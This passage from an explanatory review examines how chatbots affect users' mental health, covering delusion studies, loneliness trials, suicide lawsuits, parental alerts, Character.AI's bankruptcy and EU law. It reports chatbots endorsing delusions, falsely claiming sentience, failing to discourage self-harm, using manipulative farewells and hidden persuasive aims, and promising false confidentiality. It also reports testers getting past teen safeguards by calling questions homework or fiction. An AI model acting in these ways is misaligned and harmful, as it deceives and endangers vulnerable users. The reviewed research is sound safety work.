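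Something the labels miss could influence both the user's messages and the chatbot's. Suppose a user is becoming manic over an evening and types "go on, tell me more" about a theory. This message counts as normal because it doesn't endorse the theory, but the chatbot responds to the user's mood by elaborating on it. In the next message, the user openly endorses the theory. The chatbot appears to have prompted the endorsement, though the user might have endorsed the theory anyway.

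Labelling errors could have a similar effect. In about a third of the cases where the software labelled a user's message as delusional, most human raters disagreed. The software also used the three preceding messages as context, so a wild reply from the chatbot might have led it to label a user's ambiguous answer as delusional.

The sample is also a problem. All 19 people had severe episodes and gave their logs to a study of harm, and Moore and colleagues left out logs without signs of delusion. The study has no comparison group of people who told a chatbot something odd, received an enthusiastic reply and soon lost interest. The estimates describe how messages followed one another in conversations that went badly, and they may not hold for other people.

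Even if chatbot conversations do amplify delusions, prior vulnerability could also contribute. In Scientific American's *Truth, Romance and the Divine*, Stevie Chancellor, who worked on the study of the donated logs, suggests that AI can spark a downward spiral but does not create the biological conditions that make someone prone to delusions. The most direct test of causation would randomly assign people to a chatbot that endorses their delusions, which no ethics committee should allow.

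### Simulated patients

Researchers can run that experiment on simulated users. In *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior in mental health*, Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues (2026) tested nine chatbots with a system called SIM-VAIL. Three of the researchers also worked on the shared-delusion paper.

Each simulated user had one of five vulnerabilities (depression, psychosis, mania, obsessive-compulsive disorder or insecure attachment) and one of six aims, such as getting a belief confirmed, finding reassurance or planning something risky. Claude Sonnet 4.5 played each of the 30 resulting profiles in three conversations with each chatbot, for a total of 810 conversations of up to ten turns. Claude models also scored the chatbot's behaviour from 1 (not concerning) to 10 (clearly harmful).

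The test is based on the idea that ordinary kindness can make a particular illness worse. Encouragement suits someone nervous about a job interview, but it can harm someone who has slept for two hours, feels magnificent and is about to put all their savings into a business. Reassurance can also do harm by helping a frightened person avoid what they need to face. Safety filters designed to catch shocking replies would probably miss both kinds of response.

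Concern rose as the conversations went on, most steeply for simulated mania and psychosis, but some conversations stayed safe throughout and others worsened and then recovered. As a control, the researchers simulated healthy adults with the same six aims. The chatbots behaved less worryingly with them, so the kind of request did not fully explain the problem.

Newer models were generally safer than older ones from the same company, except for xAI's Grok. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did best, with an average score of 1.02, followed by GPT-5 with 3.02, while Grok 4 did worst. Because Claude models had played both the user and the judge, the researchers repeated the test of Claude Sonnet 4.5 with GPT-5 in both roles. Its score rose to 1.9, still below GPT-5's 3.02, although the two scores come from different judges.

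The most useful part of the study is an experiment that could not be run on the donated logs. The researchers replaced the first reply in a conversation that scored 7 or more with a safer version, let the conversation continue, and compared it with a copy that kept the original reply. The chatbot's next reply was less concerning in the edited version, and a difference remained over the following five turns, with no clear sign of fading. This supports the idea that a chatbot's earlier replies influence its later ones. But the lasting difference averaged only about 0.4 points on the ten-point scale, so one safer reply improved the later conversation only slightly.

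Changing the user message that came just before the bad reply also made the reply safer. A real user is unlikely to make that change during an episode, so the practical option is to intervene on the chatbot's side.

The simulated users were instructed to plan messages likely to make the chatbot fail, and a conversation ended once they judged that it had. Some of the rise over time is therefore to be expected, because they kept trying. Weilnhammer and colleagues describe their results as a floor for the risk. This is doubtful as an estimate of how often chatbots behave badly, because most people aren't trying to make them fail. On the other hand, ten turns is far shorter than Brooks's three weeks.

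The scores are also rather uncertain. When 27 clinicians rated a sample of exchanges, their ratings correlated with the automated judge's at 0.49 and with one another's at only 0.41. Professionals often disagree about which replies are worrying. The comparisons between chatbots, and between edited and unedited conversations, are therefore more reliable than the absolute scores.

### Newer models in old conversations

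*DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on real users' words. It used 589 conversation excerpts from 18 people. Each excerpt was up to about 20 messages long, and the researchers selected those in which the original chatbot had shown the behaviours they wanted to study. A newer model received the real history up to one of the user's messages and wrote the next reply, which a second model judged. The test then moved to the user's next real message, so the newer model's reply never affected what the user wrote.

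The table shows how often three of the 16 behaviours appeared in six sets of replies. High figures are bad in the first two columns and good in the last.

| Replies from | Endorsed a delusion | Misrepresented sentience | Discouraged self-harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| The original chatbots | 85% | 81% | 28% |
| GPT-4o, tested again | 37% | 45% | 30% |
| GPT-5.4 | 1% | 14% | 70% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 12% | 27% | 47% |
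| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 32% | 50% | 37% |
| Grok 4.20 | 62% | 66% | 37% |

The top row is a misleading baseline because the researchers picked conversations where the original replies were bad, so almost any new set could be expected to look better. GPT-4o, which probably wrote most of the original replies, did much better on its second attempt. Compared with that second attempt, GPT-5.4 is still much better, Gemini 3.1 Pro is only slightly better at avoiding delusions, and Grok 4.20 is worse. OpenAI and Google supported the work.

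Newer models did not always do better. GPT-4o endorsed delusions about twice as often as the older GPT-4 Turbo, and Google's small Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite did so more often than its predecessor. Larger models were not reliably safer either, and letting a model reason before answering made little difference. One Qwen model, from the Chinese company Alibaba, generated reasoning that it shouldn't claim to be sentient "in a scientific sense", but that within the story it was alive through the user's love.

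When the researchers added 350 earlier messages from the same conversation, the share of GPT-5.4's replies that failed to discourage self-harm rose from 30% to 41%. An additional 100 messages raised the chatbot's rate of delusional behaviour by about 4 percentage points, even after the researchers accounted for how often it had already behaved that way. A model could therefore do well on a short safety test but noticeably worse a hundred messages into a conversation.

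A drawback of using the replay method to judge new models is that it puts another chatbot's wild statements into the history as if the new model had made them, when a safer model might never have let the conversation get that far. Moore and colleagues acknowledge this. Their method measures something closer to recovery than to prevention, but Brooks needed recovery each time he asked whether it was real.

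The results could also be too optimistic. SIM-VAIL and DelusionEval both tested the models through a direct software connection. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) points out that people use apps and websites, which researchers almost never test. These products may add hidden instructions, safety filters and memory, which could make a chatbot's behaviour better or worse. Memory is a particular concern because starting a new chat would otherwise clear the history. If stored notes describe Mara's colleagues as plotting against her, the chatbot begins the next conversation with that description.

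## How much harm has been measured in users

Brooks's transcripts and the donated chat logs show how badly a conversation can go, but not how chatbots affect the far larger number of people who never donate their logs. To find out, researchers have run randomised trials, surveyed the same users a year apart and counted signs of distress. Families have also sued companies over individual deaths.

In trials that gave people a chatbot for a few weeks, average loneliness hardly changed. Regular users who gave up AI assistants for two weeks became less lonely, and people who use chatbots for companionship tend to have lower well-being than other users. Nearly all of these findings are about chatbots in general, and only one of the trials varied how much the chatbot adapted to its user.

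### A few minutes a day for a few weeks

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial by OpenAI and MIT in which 981 adults talked to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. The researchers randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or an expressive voice, and to personal topics, impersonal topics or a free choice. Loneliness, which averaged 2.22 on a scale from 1 to 4 at the start, fell very slightly, and so did participants' contact with other people. No group went without a chatbot, so the researchers warn that holidays or the time of year could explain both changes.

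The differences between the groups were tiny. People who used either voice scored 0.03 to 0.04 lower on loneliness than people who used text, and people given personal topics scored 0.03 higher than people who chose their own, while the standard deviation of the starting scores was 0.77.

Even these differences are hard to interpret, because the researchers adjusted them for how long people used the chatbot, and the voices affected that time. Participants averaged 4.35 minutes a day with text and 6.16 with the expressive voice. Comparing people who spent six minutes a day therefore matches unusually keen text users with ordinary voice users, which undoes some of the benefit of random assignment.

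The trial also found that people who spent more time with ChatGPT each day were lonelier at the end of the month, saw less of other people and were more emotionally dependent on the chatbot, even after adjustment for their starting scores. But participants chose how long to talk, so this result is only a correlation. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025) lists the questions the researchers registered in advance, which were about voice and topic, not time spent.

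A smaller trial included a comparison group without a chatbot. Guingrich and Graziano (2025), in *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, assigned 183 people either to chat with the companion app Replika or to play word games such as Wordle for at least ten minutes a day over 21 days. Among the 155 who finished, the two groups did not differ detectably in loneliness or in satisfaction with their social lives. After one week and after two, the Replika users reported a stronger wish for company and support than the other group, by about half a point on a five-point scale, but the difference had disappeared by the end. It isn't clear that this stronger wish was a bad sign, since it might lead someone to call a friend or to open the app again.

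In a follow-up four weeks later, 14 of the 65 Replika users who responded (22%) had continued using it, compared with 40 of the 65 word-game players who responded (62%). This counts against the idea that a companion chatbot makes everyone who tries it want to keep using it. However, these participants had not sought out a companion, and six of the 14 were still using Replika at the follow-up. A few people could still find it hard to give up a product that most drop easily.

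The trial offers only weak reassurance about vulnerable people. The 31 Replika users with more signs of vulnerability, such as loneliness, low self-esteem and mental health conditions, did not report a bigger effect on their social lives than the other 47. But with groups this small, a study has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if the difference is at least about 0.65 standard deviations, which would be a large effect for ten minutes of chat a day.

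The four-week trial by Kirk and colleagues could detect much smaller effects. It estimated zero difference in emotional health between people who used a warm chatbot and people who used a cold one, with a margin of error of 0.05 standard deviations either way. The topic made slightly more difference, with people who spent the month discussing their feelings ending up 0.06 standard deviations worse off than people who discussed politics. Those who discussed their feelings felt about the same as people who had talked to the chatbot only once, so the researchers suspect that the emotional conversations failed to help rather than did damage.

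### Compared with talking to a person

UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) describes a trial with 296 first-semester students. Every day for two weeks, they texted a randomly chosen fellow student, texted a chatbot designed to be a supportive friend, or wrote a single sentence in a journal. Only texting a person clearly reduced loneliness. Among students who texted the chatbot, loneliness fell by about 2%, according to 404 Media, which was no better than among those who kept a journal.

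One explanation, from the psychologist Nicholas Epley in Fortune (2026), is that talking to a chatbot doesn't make people feel known by another person. The results from Kirk and colleagues fit this, since participants came to feel less understood by the chatbot over the four weeks, whichever version they had. But the comparison between the students and the chatbot was not quite fair. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) points out that the paired students had met briefly in person, and that the chatbot may not have remembered earlier conversations. It also cites experiments in which a companion chatbot temporarily relieved loneliness about as well as a human stranger.

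The students who used the chatbot did not become lonelier on average. But chatting with it may have taken time they could have spent on something better, and this harm could grow if people gradually turn to chatbots instead of friends. *Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence* (2026) reports on a study with OpenAI in which people had five-minute conversations about personal matters every day for 28 days. Their preference for seeking support from humans fell by 10.3%, and their preference for seeking it from AI rose by 11.6%. The figures appear to come from the same 981-person trial that *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026) uses to study whom people want to confide in. Both figures measure stated preferences, and someone can become more willing to confide in a chatbot without seeing their friends any less.

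Studies lasting a few weeks may be too short to show either harm or benefit. *From Momentary Emotion Inference to Sustained Emotion Support* (2026) cites a meta-analysis of 32 randomised trials that found short-term improvements in depression and anxiety but no significant long-term effect. Most of the trials followed people for eight weeks or less.

### Taking the chatbot away

Most participants in these trials had not chosen to use a chatbot regularly. *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (2026), a trial published in November, recruited people who had. Participants had used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day for at least a month, and 2,895 of them were willing to give up AI assistants for $40 a week. Researchers randomly assigned them to stop for either 14 days or one day. Those who stopped for 14 days became less lonely and had more contact with other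 people.

This is the best evidence so far that regular chatbot use harms users socially. It does not necessarily conflict with the earlier trials, because removing an established habit is a bigger change than adding five or ten minutes of conversation a day.

The reason for the improvement is less clear. Participants gave up everything the assistant did for them, not just conversations about their feelings. Someone who can't ask ChatGPT about a tax form may ask a colleague instead, and that would count as social contact. Participants also knew which group they were in, so those who gave up the assistant for two weeks may have expected to feel better and answered accordingly. The trial also left out anyone who would not stop for $40 a week, a group that probably includes the most attached users.

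### Companion users a year later

Researchers have mostly used surveys to study people who choose chatbots for company. In *Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being* (2025; published in *Nature Human Behaviour* in 2026), Zhang, Zhao and colleagues surveyed 1,131 American adults who used Character.AI, an app where people talk to invented characters. About 12% said they used the app mainly for companionship. Their well-being was roughly half a point lower, on a seven-point scale, than that of people who used it mainly for other purposes, such as entertainment. The well-being gap between single people and people in a relationship was about the same size.

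Heavy use alone did not go with lower well-being. The researchers scored intensity of use by combining time spent with questions about habit and attachment. Among people whose main purpose was not companionship, each additional standard deviation of intensity went with 0.30 points more well-being. For companionship users, the model lowers that figure by 0.31:

0.30 − 0.31 = −0.01

Among companionship users, heavy users were therefore no worse off than light users, but heavier use was not linked to higher well-being as it was for everyone else. For willingness to share personal matters, the same calculation gives 0.08 − 0.38 = −0.30, so companionship users who were more willing to confide in the chatbot had noticeably lower well-being.

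The researchers acknowledge that their survey can't establish whether chatbot use or lower well-being came first. Stanford HAI's own account, *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds*, emphasises the possibility that chatbot use lowers well-being, but the survey fits the reverse equally well.

Some of the same researchers then followed Character.AI users for about a year in *Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026). They surveyed 1,182 people and were able to survey 439 of them again. The two studies probably share many participants. Both recruited through the same website with the same entry conditions, and their starting samples match to within about half a percentage point on gender, relationship status and length of app use. The second study should therefore not count as independent confirmation of the first.

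The 63% drop-out rate is high, though about 95% of those who dropped out had left the recruitment website and could not be contacted. People who returned had started with lower well-being and had used chatbots less intensively than those who dropped out. The researchers corrected for this statistically, but the correction may not remove unmeasured differences.

How people used the app at the start did not directly predict their well-being a year later, but the researchers found an indirect link. People who had used chatbots intensively tended to keep doing so, and those who were still doing so had lower well-being than expected from their earlier scores. This link was very weak. Each standard deviation of additional intensity at the start was associated with a 0.03 standard deviation decrease in well-being through this route.

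The researchers also tested whether chatbots were displacing human company. At the second survey, one standard deviation more intensity went with 0.17 standard deviations less time spent with other people in person. One standard deviation more time with people, in turn, went with about 0.14 standard deviations more well-being. Multiplying the two gives the part of the link that runs through human contact:

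−0.17 × 0.14 ≈ −0.02

That is about a fiftieth of a standard deviation, or a few hundredths of a point on the seven-point scale. An average this small could hide larger losses among a few people, but the study gives no evidence of such a group.

The year between surveys also gives only limited help in establishing cause, because all three measurements in this chain (chatbot use, time with other people and well-being) come from the second survey, and the first did not ask about time with other people. Mara, who moved to a new city after a separation, would fit the pattern even if chatbots had no effect on her. She would see fewer people, feel worse and talk to a chatbot more because of the move.

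One of the researchers' own checks adds to this doubt. They estimated chatbot use between the two surveys as a weighted average of the starting and final figures. The more weight they gave the starting figure, the weaker the link between estimated use and final well-being became. This would be expected if people used chatbots more when they were already unhappy, but a short-lived effect of chatbots on well-being could also explain it.

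### Counting people in distress

OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that in a given week 0.15% of ChatGPT's users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning, and 0.07% showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time, so 0.07% was about 560,000 people. With 1.2 billion weekly users and the same percentages, the numbers would be 1.8 million and 840,000.

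These are counts of people who showed signs of distress, whether or not ChatGPT harmed them. Many would have been in distress anyway. Suppose that out of 1,000 users who mention suicidal plans, a chatbot makes 50 worse, helps 100 and has no effect on the other 850. The company would count 1,000 users, the same number as if the chatbot had made 300 worse and helped nobody.

The count could even rise because a chatbot had improved, if people became more willing to tell it how they felt. It would also leave out people who were harmed by the chatbot but never mentioned the harm, such as someone who stopped seeing friends.

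Rare conditions are also hard to count accurately. If software wrongly flagged just 0.1% of users who had no signs of psychosis or mania, the false alarms alone would exceed the 0.07% of users that OpenAI reported. The reported figure could therefore be much too high, unless the company corrected for such errors. It could also be too low, if many people in the middle of an episode write nothing that the software detects.

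Psychiatric records are a more direct measure of harm because a clinician has examined the patient. Danish psychiatrists searched the notes of nearly 54,000 patients for mentions of chatbots and found 38 (about 7 in every 10,000) whose chatbot use appeared to have harmed them, most often by worsening delusions. The search would have missed anyone whose clinician never asked about chatbots or didn't write down the answer. The notes also can't establish that a patient would have stayed well without the chatbot.

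Online accounts are easier to collect but can't be used to estimate how common harm is. Zhu, Coifman and Jin (2026), in *Understanding Risk and Dependency in AI Chatbot Use from User Discourse*, analysed 2,428 posts from two Reddit forums, one about the dangers of AI and the other about chatbot addiction. Problems with self-control were the most common subject, as would be expected from these forums. The posts are more useful for learning how the people who wrote them experience dependence, including guilt, relapses and attempts to quit.

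Reviews of the research have similar limits. *The AI Chatbots That Tech Companies Are Aggressively Pushing to Billions* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) describes a review that links emotional relationships with chatbots to addiction-like attachment, worsening symptoms and self-harm. These findings show which harms researchers should look for, but don't establish how common they are. *Human-like conversational agents as social partners* is more precise. It treats dependency and the displacement of human contact as documented in some groups but not yet measured as causal effects across the population.

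### What the courts have been asked to decide

A lawsuit examines one person's history in far more detail than a survey can. Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, the company behind Character.AI, and Google in October 2024. Her son Sewell Setzer had died by suicide that February, aged 14, after months of conversations with the app's chatbots. She alleged that the company's design of the product drew children into harmful dependence. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida allowed most of the case to proceed and declined, at that stage, to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech. The companies agreed in January 2026 to settle this case and several others, so no court ruled on whether the chatbot caused his death.

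In *Raine v. OpenAI*, filed in California in August 2025, the parents of Adam Raine, who died by suicide at 16, allege that ChatGPT discussed methods with him and discouraged him from confiding in his family. In its answer that November, OpenAI denied that ChatGPT had caused his death. It argued that he had broken its terms of use, that he had experienced suicidal thoughts before he started using ChatGPT, and that the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times. Some claims from both sides could be true, because a chatbot can repeatedly direct someone to seek help and still give dangerous replies, and it can make an already suicidal person worse.

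Other families have made similar allegations. Zhu and colleagues mention Amaurie Lacey, who died by suicide at 17 in June 2025, after a chatbot reportedly gave him information about how to do it. If that account is accurate, the chatbot clearly failed, but the failure needn't have involved a feedback loop, because a chatbot with no memory and no engagement training could give the same answer to a single question.

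In March 2026, a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube negligent in a case brought by a young woman who said she had become addicted to their services as a child. The case is relevant to closed loops because it was about the design of the services, not only individual posts. But it concerned feeds, with features such as endless scrolling, so it can't settle whether a chatbot causes similar harm.

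Civil courts generally ask whether a claim is more likely than not to be true. A jury could correctly find that a product harmed one claimant even if most users come to no harm, or reject a claim for lack of proof even if the product harms thousands of others. Company documents disclosed in these cases may be more useful to researchers than the verdicts, because they can show which metrics engineers were trying to increase and what staff knew about the effects.

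### Separating the loop from the chatbot

Lawsuits and counts of harm can't separate the effect of adaptation from everything else about a product. A randomised trial can do this only if its groups differ in how the chatbot adapts.

| Trial | People | Length | What differed between groups | Did the trial isolate adaptation? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fang and colleagues | 981 | 4 weeks | Text or voice, and topic | No |
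| Guingrich and Graziano | 183 | 3 weeks | Replika or word games | No |
| UBC | 296 | 2 weeks | A chatbot, a fellow student or a journal | No |
| *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* | 2,895 | 2 weeks | 14 days or 1 day without AI assistants | No |
| Kirk and colleagues | 2,028 | 4 weeks | Warmth, topic, and memory on or off | Partly, through memory |

In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, memory made no detectable difference to participants' health, so a chatbot probably doesn't harm the average person by remembering them, at least within a month. But even the chatbots without memory could adapt during each conversation. None of the versions learned from users' reactions during the trial, so the result doesn't show whether training chatbots on those reactions causes harm.

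To test that loop, a company could train two versions of the same model that differ only in whether users' reactions and return visits count towards the reward. It could randomly assign users to four groups for six months, giving each group one of the versions, with or without memory. Before the trial and every month during it, researchers would ask users about loneliness, sleep and time spent with other people. If engagement training does harm, people using that version should do worse, and comparing the groups with and without memory would show whether memory adds to the effect. A fifth group, paid not to use chatbots, would show how much of any harm comes from using chatbots at all.

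If the company already trains its chatbot on users' reactions, it could remove that reward from the version some users get and leave the product unchanged for the others, so it would not have to expose anyone to additional risk.

Detecting a difference of 0.05 standard deviations in well-being between two groups would take about 6,300 people in each, which is easy for a company with hundreds of millions of users. Deaths are much harder to study. If the suicide rate were the worldwide 8.9 per 100,000 a year, researchers would need to follow roughly 260,000 people in each group for a year to have an 80% chance of detecting that one version of the AI had doubled it. They would also need access to death records and would have to stop the trial as soon as one version looked dangerous.

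A less direct approach would make use of companies' frequent practice of releasing new versions in stages. If a more engaging version reached some regions a month before others, researchers could compare psychiatric admissions in both groups of regions before and after each release. They would need only release dates from the company and admission figures from health services. But the effect would have to be fairly large to detect, because most people in any region would not be heavy users of that chatbot.

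## Safeguards and laws

Without waiting for trials like these, companies and lawmakers have introduced break reminders, age limits, parental alerts and new legal duties since 2025, often after lawsuits over the deaths of teenagers. How much each measure can help depends on which part of the feedback loop it changes. To run a closed loop, a system must detect how a person reacts, score the reaction against a goal, choose what to say next, and keep the person in contact long enough to repeat the process.

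| Measure | What it changes | Does the company have to identify vulnerable users? | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward something other than engagement | The goal | No | Changes how a chatbot behaves; effect on users unknown |
| Leave distressed users' reactions out of training | What counts towards the goal | Yes | Related filters worked unevenly in simulations |
| Stop farewell tactics | What the chatbot says | No | People leave sooner after a neutral goodbye |
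| Send sensitive chats to a safer model | What the chatbot says | Yes | Models differ widely in replayed conversations |
| Label manipulative tactics | How the user reads a reply | No | A large effect in one experiment |
| Break reminders | Length of contact | No | Little direct evidence for chatbots |
| Age limits | Who is in contact | Only by age | Easy to evade, according to one state |
| Parental alerts | Who else knows | Yes | Reached two of four test parents |

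### Changing the goal

Meta's experiment with hearts is the best evidence that changing a chatbot's reward changes its behaviour. The chatbot said "bye" more often when the researchers gave more weight to hearts, so reducing that weight should make it say "bye" less often. The researchers didn't measure whether users were better off when it did.

A company also has to change what it optimises for in both training and product testing. If it stops training on users' reactions but still picks the version with the most return visits, testing can bring back behaviour that training no longer rewards.

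A narrower measure is to leave out the reactions of people who seem distressed. In the invented company with 1,000 users, 20 of them rewarded harmful replies. Suppose a filter recognises 18 of the 20 and discards their ratings. The other two make up about 0.2% of the remaining users, and the chance that a batch of 160 conversations includes at least one of them is:

1 − 0.998¹⁶⁰ ≈ 27%

If the chatbot tries a harmful reply on that user, the reply still goes to the top of the batch. The filter would slow the learning considerably but might not stop it, which fits the mixed results Williams and colleagues got from removing harmful conversations. The filter would also discard useful complaints, though staff could read these without feeding them into training.

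### Changing what the chatbot says

Ending farewell tactics is probably the easiest of these measures to adopt and to check. In the experiment by De Freitas and colleagues, people left much sooner after a neutral goodbye than after a manipulative one. A regulator could test any companion app by saying goodbye to it a few hundred times. But a chatbot still rewarded for return visits could learn to apply the same pressure earlier in the conversation, where this test would miss it.

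OpenAI began sending some sensitive conversations to a different model in September 2025. The choice of model matters, since some models endorsed delusions far less often than others in replayed conversations. But even GPT-5.4, which did best, discouraged self-harm less reliably when given a longer history, and simulated chats improved only slightly after researchers replaced one bad reply. The safer model should therefore take over early and stay for the rest of the conversation.

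Another approach leaves the chatbot's replies unchanged but points out manipulation in them to the user. Smith and colleagues tested this in October 2026 with an interface called DISARM. Their 488 participants asked for advice from a chatbot with a hidden harmful aim, such as nudging someone who wanted financial help towards high-risk decisions. About half saw an ordinary chat window. The others got a notice after the third reply that the chatbot could be manipulative. From then on, a tag under a reply showed whether it applied emotional, cognitive or social pressure. Participants could open the reply to see the manipulative phrase highlighted, with the name of the tactic and the motive behind it.

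People in the ordinary chat moved 15.3 points towards the chatbot's aim on a 100-point scale, compared with 3.3 points for those with DISARM. That is a large difference for a change to the interface, but no group got the opening notice without the tags, so the notice alone might have produced much of it.

The tags were also more accurate than a real product's could be, because the chatbot had to choose a tactic before writing each reply and the interface displayed that choice. When the researchers tried to detect tactics from the text alone, two of them agreed only moderately on 100 replies. A language model's labels hardly matched theirs, scoring between 0.01 and 0.11 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. A chatbot that has learned manipulation from rewards has no chosen tactic to display, so the method doesn't yet work on the systems where it would be most useful.

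Participants with DISARM still carried on without resistance in about 40% of their messages, and challenged the chatbot's motives in fewer than one in 20. The disclosures lowered their opinion of the chatbot's ethics more than their intention to follow its advice. Smith and colleagues worry about creating a "protective honeypot", an interface that warns people about a manipulative chatbot while implying that they can safely keep talking to it. The study recruited people who wanted advice, not people in crisis. Every chatbot in it was manipulative, so we don't know how false alarms would affect trust in an honest one.

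### Limiting contact

OpenAI added break reminders for long sessions in August 2025, and some laws now require a reminder every three hours. Allan Brooks averaged about 14 hours a day with ChatGPT over three weeks, so under a three-hour rule he would have seen about four reminders a day. They probably would not have helped him, since his own 50 requests for a reality check did not. Someone like Mara, who talks for 40 minutes at 2 a.m., would finish before the first reminder appeared.

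Character.AI went much further. Nolan (2025), in *Character.AI bans teens from talking to its chatbots amid mounting lawsuits*, reported that the company would end open-ended chats for under-18s by 25 November 2025. Until then, it would cap these chats at two hours a day and gradually lower the cap. Under-18s could still make videos and stories with the characters, and a new system would estimate users' ages.

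This removes the conversational loop completely, but only for children the system identifies as minors. The Kentucky Attorney General's lawsuit against the company, *Commonwealth of Kentucky v. Character Technologies, Inc* (2026), alleges that children could still get into open-ended chats by entering a false birthdate. It also alleges that the replacement Stories feature let minors set up romantic and violent scenarios. These are allegations, but children have long used false birthdates to get around age checks. Stricter checks usually require collecting identity documents or face scans from adults too.

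Meetali Jain, a lawyer for several families suing the company, called the ban a good first step. She told Nolan that the company had not addressed how suddenly losing a companion might affect teenagers who depended on one, and had not changed the design features that create dependence in adults as well as teenagers. The second criticism seems more important, because an age limit does not protect lonely adults.

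### Parental alerts and the people behind them

ChatGPT lets parents link their account to a teenager's. According to Brinsa's *Kids' Chatbot Secrets Now Have a Starting Bid*, software looks for signs that the teenager might hurt themselves, and a small team of trained reviewers decides whether to send the parent a warning, which doesn't include the conversation.

In October 2026, the Center for Countering Digital Harm, a campaign group, tested this with four accounts registered to 13-year-olds in Britain, Ireland, the United States and Canada. Researchers used each account to ask 30 questions about suicide, eating disorders and drugs. The British and Irish parents received a warning within 15 minutes of the first questions about suicide and self-harm. The American and Canadian parents received none, though the researchers checked for at least five days. No parent received a warning about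 the questions on eating disorders.

The researchers judged 49 of the 120 first answers harmful. They then persisted with the other 71 for up to 20 minutes each, often by describing the question as homework or fiction, and the total rose to 98. OpenAI objected that researchers don't apply this method consistently to different AI products. The figures show how well the safeguards resist persistence, but they don't measure how often ordinary teenagers get harmful answers.

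Common Sense Media, a children's media charity, ran a second set of tests. *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk* (Bonifacic, 2026) reports that the charity found failures in five key areas, and *ChatGPT's teen suicide safeguards failed to alert parents* (Chakarian, 2026) covers the missing alerts. According to Brinsa, the charity's testers did receive alerts, but only on older accounts with weeks of sensitive history. On new accounts, testers could discuss suicide or disordered eating for up to an hour without triggering one. This might explain some of the missing alerts in the other test, which used accounts about a day old and started a new conversation for each question.

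Human review is also slow. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that cannot keep up with the disturbing content among millions of ChatGPT messages. Rough arithmetic shows why. OpenAI's estimate implies that about 1.8 million users a week now show signs of possible suicidal planning. Suppose software catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else:

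1.62 million correct flags + 12 million false ones ≈ 13.6 million a week

If each alert takes two minutes to read, the company would need about 11,000 full-time reviewers, or about 1,350 if there were no false alarms. A small team can therefore read only a selection, and the software that chooses it matters more than the reviewers.

### The dispute over monitoring

To give better alerts, the software would have to monitor a teenager's mood more closely, over weeks, and keep a record of it. That record would be just as useful to anyone who wanted to sell the teenager something when they felt low.

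Critics of monitoring conclude that companies should not build such detectors. People confide in chatbots because the conversation feels private, and some would stop asking for help if they expected a stranger to read their messages or a parent to hear about them. Given numbers like those above, most of the people a reviewer reads about would not be at risk. Labelling them could also stigmatise them, as Mehta and colleagues warned.

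Defenders of safety detectors can reply that a chatbot processes everything Mara types whether or not it has one. In the sales experiment by Jiang and colleagues, most of the models used customers' distress or money troubles as a selling point without a separate score for vulnerability. Refusing to build a safety detector would remove the protection but not the ability to exploit people.

That seems right about a single conversation, but a stored score can outlast the conversation, and the company can combine it with other records, use it for advertising or pass it to somebody else. A sensible compromise would let software recognise a crisis, act on it and then discard the result, without giving the advertising or engagement teams access. This would rule out alerts that depend on weeks of history. It would also rely on the company keeping its promises and continuing to exist.

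### Character.AI's chats in the bankruptcy court

Character Technologies, the company behind Character.AI, filed for bankruptcy protection in Delaware on 12 October 2026, according to its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026). It asked to sell its assets free of earlier claims, as far as the law allows.

Smirks and Pangs Acquisition made the opening bid for the app, its models and its users' chats. It offered $10 million on condition that the court let the chats be transferred without users being asked for consent again (Rijo, 2026, *Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent*). The bidder was a few days old, and the company later named the fund behind it as Octave Fund I.

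Forty-two attorneys general objected to the sale of Character.AI's assets. The California Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Bonta Opposes Asset Sale of Character.AI Amid Child Safety Concerns* (2026) put the number of American accounts at more than 21 million, over 2.1 million of them registered to minors. The data included risk scores that Character.AI had given to users it flagged, according to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Chat Sale* (2026), which summarises the attorneys general's account. If so, the assets for sale included records created at least partly to assess risk.

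*Character.AI’s December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids’ Data* (Jones, 2026) describes a test by two consumer groups in which a chatbot posing as a therapist promised, "Anything you share here stays just between you and me." Jones wants the court to pause Character.AI's bankruptcy sale until it knows whether the company had a right to collect the data behind its models. Oregon's attorney general had already obtained a court-appointed monitor to review the transfer of chats (Oregon Department of Justice, *Keeping Kids Safe*, 2026).

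Smirks and Pangs won the auction. *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) values the bid at over $32 million in cash and other consideration. The cash part is $24.7 million, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026). Disney is to pay $20 million for a licence to some of the technology and for certain legal claims. The court has not yet approved either deal and is due to consider them on 7 and 8 December. Character.ai expects to complete both around the end of the month.

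Character.AI denies selling data to a data buyer. It says the buyer will keep the app running, the chats are moving so that users don't lose them, and under-18 accounts and their data won't transfer. Nothing public suggests that the buyer plans to exploit anyone. But if Kentucky is right about false birthdates, some children's chats will transfer as adults'. Excluding under-18 accounts also can't remove anything the models have already learned from them.

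### The EU's ban on manipulation

The EU's AI Act bans two kinds of manipulative AI, and the bans have applied since February 2025. Article 5(1)(a) covers a system if all of the following are true:

1. It uses subliminal techniques, or purposefully manipulative or deceptive ones.
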